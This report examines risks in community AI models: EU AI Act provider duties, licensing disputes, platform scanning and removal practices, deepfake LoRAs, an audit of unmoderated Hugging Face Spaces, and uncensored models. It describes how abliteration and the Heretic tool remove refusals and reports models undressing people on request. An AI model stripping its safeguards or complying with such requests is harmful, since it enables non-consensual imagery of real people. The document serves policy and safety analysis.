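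Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed, since a small LoRA or a merge can remove most of its refusals. The guidelines partly allow for this. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by another law firm, says that the one-third figure is only indicative and that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, a modification that uses little computing power could therefore make someone a provider, but the FAQ does not suggest that the Commission expects this. The FAQ still had the one-third threshold in April 2026, and no later change is apparent.

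When a company builds another developer's model into a product, that developer normally remains responsible for the model and the company for the product, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The exception is when the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. Most hobbyists are therefore not responsible as model providers for what their fine-tunes and merges add. The base model's developer didn't make those changes, so in practice the product's maker is mainly the one who has to deal with them.

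The AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from part of its rules, but not if the developer charges for commercial use (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). That appears to exclude from the exemption the Flux models that Black Forest Labs offers under both a non-commercial and a paid license.

### Disputes and enforcement

No court appears to have ruled on whether a community fine-tune or merge broke a license. Most known disputes are complaints between users, or between users and platforms. In *Civitai models replicated on other platforms*, the creator Adel_ reports that the model Fluxmania V5 appeared on the rival site Tensor.Art within hours of its release on Civitai. Tensor.Art removed that copy on request, but Adel_ says such complaints usually get no response.

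*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one license conflict in 52 percent of the software supply chains it studied. Its definition of a conflict is strict and includes some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by publication.

Rights holders have had more success against a shared dataset. Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated labeled as MIT-licensed. The Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023, according to a 2026 study of license chains by Jewitt and colleagues. Developers had already trained models on it.

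A base model's developer can also affect community models by changing its policy. In July 2025 Stability AI banned the use of its models to generate sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability's "Core Models" from its generator and delete pictures rated R or higher that users had made with those models or their derivatives, fewer than 6,000 in total. Wagner and Cetinic had found far more explicit images than that on Civitai, so the deletion can't have covered every descendant of Stable Diffusion.

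## What hosting platforms check, label and remove

Companies usually get community models from a hosting site, mainly Hugging Face or, for images, Civitai. Both sites scan uploaded files for malicious code and ban some kinds of content. Neither describes routinely running uploaded models to test how they behave, so a model with unwanted behavior can pass every check.

### Scanning for malicious code

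A model file should contain only numbers, but some file formats can also hold program code. The best-known is pickle, a format for saving data from Python programs. Code hidden in a pickle file can run as soon as someone loads the model, and could steal passwords or install other software.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file in a model's repository (its folder on the site) whenever the repository changes. If a file looks unsafe, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. Scanners from several outside companies also check the files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code in a model file is often harmless, so security company JFrog's scanner analyzes what the code does. Another scanner, from Protect AI, looks for known tricks in pickle and other file formats. Civitai has a similar check, and its *ModelClamScan* describes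 how developers can run the antivirus program ClamAV on a model file.

None of these scans can detect a behavior that comes from the weights. A LoRA that draws every woman undressed and a language model with a backdoor both consist of ordinary numbers. "No threats found" on a model's page means that the file is probably safe to open, but the model may still be unsafe to use.

### Descriptions and adult-content labels

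Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to describe their models. The page for DataLab's text classifier *moderation_binary_classification* shows "No model card" in place of a description.

Hugging Face has a "not-for-all-audiences" tag for adult material. It says visitors to a tagged page see a pop-up and have to click "View Content" to continue, unless they have turned the warning off. A developer whose program downloads the files directly may never see the pop-up. The tag also doesn't distinguish a model that can draw nudes on request from one that draws them unasked, the difference that matters most for a portrait app.

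Civitai checks more of the material that surrounds a model. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company's post about its moderation, lists programs that scan prompts, model descriptions, comments and usernames. Other programs classify the images that people upload or generate on the site and look for celebrities. Civitai also works with Thorn, a child-safety organization, to detect sexual images of children. Users contribute millions of image ratings a month through a moderation game.

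Some of these checks cover what models produce, but they are applied to one image at a time and only on Civitai. They don't apply when a company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers.

Civitai has also committed to assessing its own "first-party" models for their potential to generate child sexual abuse material. One method it mentions is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Red teaming tests a model's behavior, but the commitment doesn't cover the models hobbyists upload.

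### Reports and removal

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the person chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. This could help with inherited behavior, because someone who discovers that a story model gives dangerous medical advice can warn later visitors.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records in *Hugging Face Content Policy* that the site can remove content, disable access to it or suspend accounts. Users who disagree with a decision can complain. One clause, which ConductAtlas associates with Australian users, requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that a model could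 generate child abuse or pro-terror material, and leaves any testing to them.

These rules mostly cover a model's purpose and whether the people it depicts have consented. A checkpoint that draws fictional women nude when the prompt asks for a business portrait probably breaks none of them. Hugging Face says it may also moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes, so it could act against such a model, but it states no standard for unrequested nudity.

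### Models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models made to imitate real people. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads in total by the end of 2024. Four fifths of the models were LoRAs. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such model, but a single user had uploaded 975.

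They also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on both sites, leaving out models that few people used. Judging by their names and descriptions, about 1,900 of the 10,191 models on Civitai imitated real people, compared with about 200 of the 5,158 on Hugging Face. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the Civitai group contained only LoRAs. Across both sites, 96 percent of the models that imitated real people depicted women.

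At the time, Hugging Face banned content that depicted people without their consent but still hosted about 200 of these models. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but didn't explicitly ban models that could make them. An uploader could therefore share a LoRA for making nude pictures of an actress as long as the sample images showed her clothed.

Enforcement seems to have worked better for models that depict children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to depict minors photorealistically. They also cite Civitai's own report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month.

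For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate images, so their figures show what people made the models for, not how the models behave. But some creators described the behavior themselves. One warned that training on explicit pictures had biased the model's photographs toward nudity. Another wrote that a model "seems to have a higher chance of revealing clothing/nsfw". A company would want to know this before merging such a LoRA into a portrait model, but nothing makes the creator of a merge repeat the warning.

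### Payment companies and Civitai's bans

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and stopped users from earning money from content showing real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Despite these changes, the site would stop taking credit cards on May 23, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

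The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on non-consensual intimate images that President Trump had signed that week.

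Civitai's rival Tensor.Art soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models too. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* again reported that the reason was pressure from payment companies.

Civitai regained card payments in October 2025 by launching Civitai Green, a separate site without adult content where customers can pay through Stripe. According to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, published by the competing service Sogni, Civitai moved its full catalog, image generator and adult community in April 2026 to civitai.red, which accepts only cryptocurrency. Civitai's November 2026 change log, reproduced in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*, also includes the new address.

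Payment companies brought about changes within weeks that years of criticism had not. But the demands Civitai has described concern subjects such as real people and incest, and none requires testing how a model responds to an ordinary prompt.

### The 2026 audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small web apps that let visitors run a model in their browser without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited these apps for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. The audit had three parts:

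1. **Code.** They collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. For those that produce images or video, a language model read the source code to see whether the creator had included any moderation.
2. **Capability.** They identified the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked for the "same pose, same face, but topless".
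3. **Demand.** They set up image-editing Spaces of their own, without advertising them for adult use, and recorded visitors' requests for a week. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture.

Only 3 percent of the Spaces in the first part checked their output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. Most of the Spaces that checked their output used a safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. The language model could have missed some moderation, for example if a Space sent its pictures to an outside service with its own filter. But in the second part, seven of the nine models undressed the woman at the first request, without a jailbreak attempt.

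In the third part, visitors submitted 1,081 different requests, and another language model classified 73 percent of them as sexual. In 83 percent of the sexual requests, or about 61 percent of all requests, visitors wanted to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the picture. Ninety-five percent of the people they targeted this way were women. In 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, the target was a minor.

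Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound because they hadn't promoted their Spaces as adult tools. But the figure could be too high. Visitors may have reworded their requests and tried again after getting the error message, which would inflate the figure if people making sexual requests did so more often than others. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Even a much lower figure would mean that misuse of such apps is common.

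The researchers and visitors asked for the sexual pictures, so the audit measured misuse and missing refusals rather than unrequested nudity. It doesn't show whether a community fine-tune removed the refusals or the base models never had any. Either way, a company's photo editor built on one of the seven models will undress people in photos on request unless the company adds its own safeguards.

### Hugging Face's reply and the senator's letter

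Two days after the audit appeared, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) puts the number of Spaces in the code review at nearly 500. According to the letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. But the company reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

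Hassan asked what technical limits prevented this, how the company reviewed a Space before it became public, and how many Spaces it had removed. She also asked whether Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer or an outside service was responsible for preventing misuse. She requested answers by August 20.

Hugging Face's point about filtering is reasonable, because a Space can run almost any program and one filter may not fit them all. Testing an app before or soon after it goes online would be easier than checking every request. On August 5, AI Forensics reported that it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can generate non-consensual intimate images, and that it had used the prototype to find Spaces that can. The prototype tests for only that behavior, but the same approach could in principle test models for others, such as sexualized answers to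 neutral prompts. There is no sign that Hugging Face has adopted the prototype.

### Laws on "nudify" tools

Most earlier laws on intimate deepfakes targeted the people who share them. A 2024 EU directive, for example, requires member states to criminalize making sexually explicit manipulated images of people and publishing them without consent.

The European Parliament also approved a ban on the tools on June 16, 2026, as part of a package of changes to the AI Act. The ban was due to take effect on December 2, but the EU's Council still had to adopt the package formally when Bouchaud and Semenzin published their audit in July. If it did so on schedule, the ban has been in force for a few days as of early December 2026. As of July, the UK was also taking steps toward a ban, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

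Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the EU ban as covering AI systems designed to create non-consensual sexual images and those without reasonable safeguards against creating them. The second category could matter for inherited behavior, because a photo editor not intended to undress people might break the law if its underlying model does so on request and the company hasn't added a filter.

How the ban applies to hosting sites is less certain. A Space is a working app and looks much like the AI systems the ban covers, but a LoRA file does nothing until someone loads it into a program. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, stresses that the tools don't need to be apps.

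### Uncensored models

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic". Abliteration removes the small part of a model's internals that largely determines whether it refuses a request. Heretic is a program that removes refusals automatically.

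That is only about 0.2 percent of the site's 2.9 million models, but the tags miss some models without refusals. A merge may lack the tag even if one of its components has it, and a name like Tiefighter doesn't show that the model has an uncensored ancestor.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but it doesn't ban uncensored models as such. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator stayed up, as did other people's models advertised for use in cyberattacks. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

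The name may have made the difference. If so, a creator can easily evade the rule by deleting the word "offensive" without changing the model's weights. The code-sharing site GitHub looks more broadly at synthetic media tools, considering how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what support its maintainers provide. GitHub would catch more disguised projects this way, but it still judges a project mainly by its presentation and purpose, so a company that wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests has to test it.

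### The case for open hosting

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the site will remain open to models from every developer and that users won't need Nvidia's chips. He says Nvidia could improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but announces no new tests or rules for uploads.

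Huang argues that open models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced systems without training their own, and that they keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. He has a financial interest in this argument, since Nvidia profits when more organizations run AI models. But the benefit is real, because many of the more than 200,000 companies that use Hugging Face could not afford to train a model from scratch.

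Openness also makes inherited behavior easier to investigate, because the most precise ways of tracing it need the model's files.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, argues that removing refusals turns a model into "an answering machine" but doesn't make it malicious. Such a model is useful to writers of violent fiction, and determined criminals can remove refusals themselves. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward replies that doing this privately is still different from offering the result to everyone. His distinction seems right for the most capable models. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, and complied with every harmful request in a separate set once its restrictions were gone.

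Clear labels and test results would help a company that only wants a livelier story model more than a ban would, because the company could then knowingly choose an uncensored model and add safeguards.

### What removal does to copies and descendants

Removing a model from a site stops new downloads there but doesn't affect copies people have already made. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that after Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A public search tool helped people find the copies. When a reporter sent Hugging Face links to some of them, it removed several but left others online, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company said it was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it.

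For a product that already uses the model, the result depends on where its copy is:

- If the product downloads the model from the site whenever a server starts, it may stop working.
- If the company has saved the weights on its own servers, nothing changes.
- If somebody has merged the model into another one, the merge still contains its share of the weight difference. Removing Spring Dragon from Hugging Face, for example, would not remove its influence from Slerpeno, Xwin-MLewd or Tiefighter.

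A site can also restrict a model without removing it. After Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses, Civitai restricted the affected models but left them available for download. SDXL and its derivatives weren't affected, so products that use SDXL merges such as Juggernaut XL could continue as before.

Removal can make an inherited behavior harder to fix. If the site has deleted a component and nobody kept a copy, a company can't test it separately or subtract it from a merge. The model's page may also disappear, along with the recipe, the maker's warnings and any public reports of bad behavior.

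Neither Hugging Face nor Civitai describes a system for notifying people who have downloaded a removed model or built something from it. Hugging Face's malware warnings and public reports can help people who visit the model's page, but a company that downloaded the file a year ago may have no reason to return. Hugging Face could use its base-model field to notify the creators of models that list the removed one as a parent. These notices still wouldn't reach the creators of descendants with incomplete records, or product makers who never published a model.

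A company that uses a community model therefore has to watch for problems itself. It should keep a dated copy of each component and its page, and check the original page regularly for warnings or removal.
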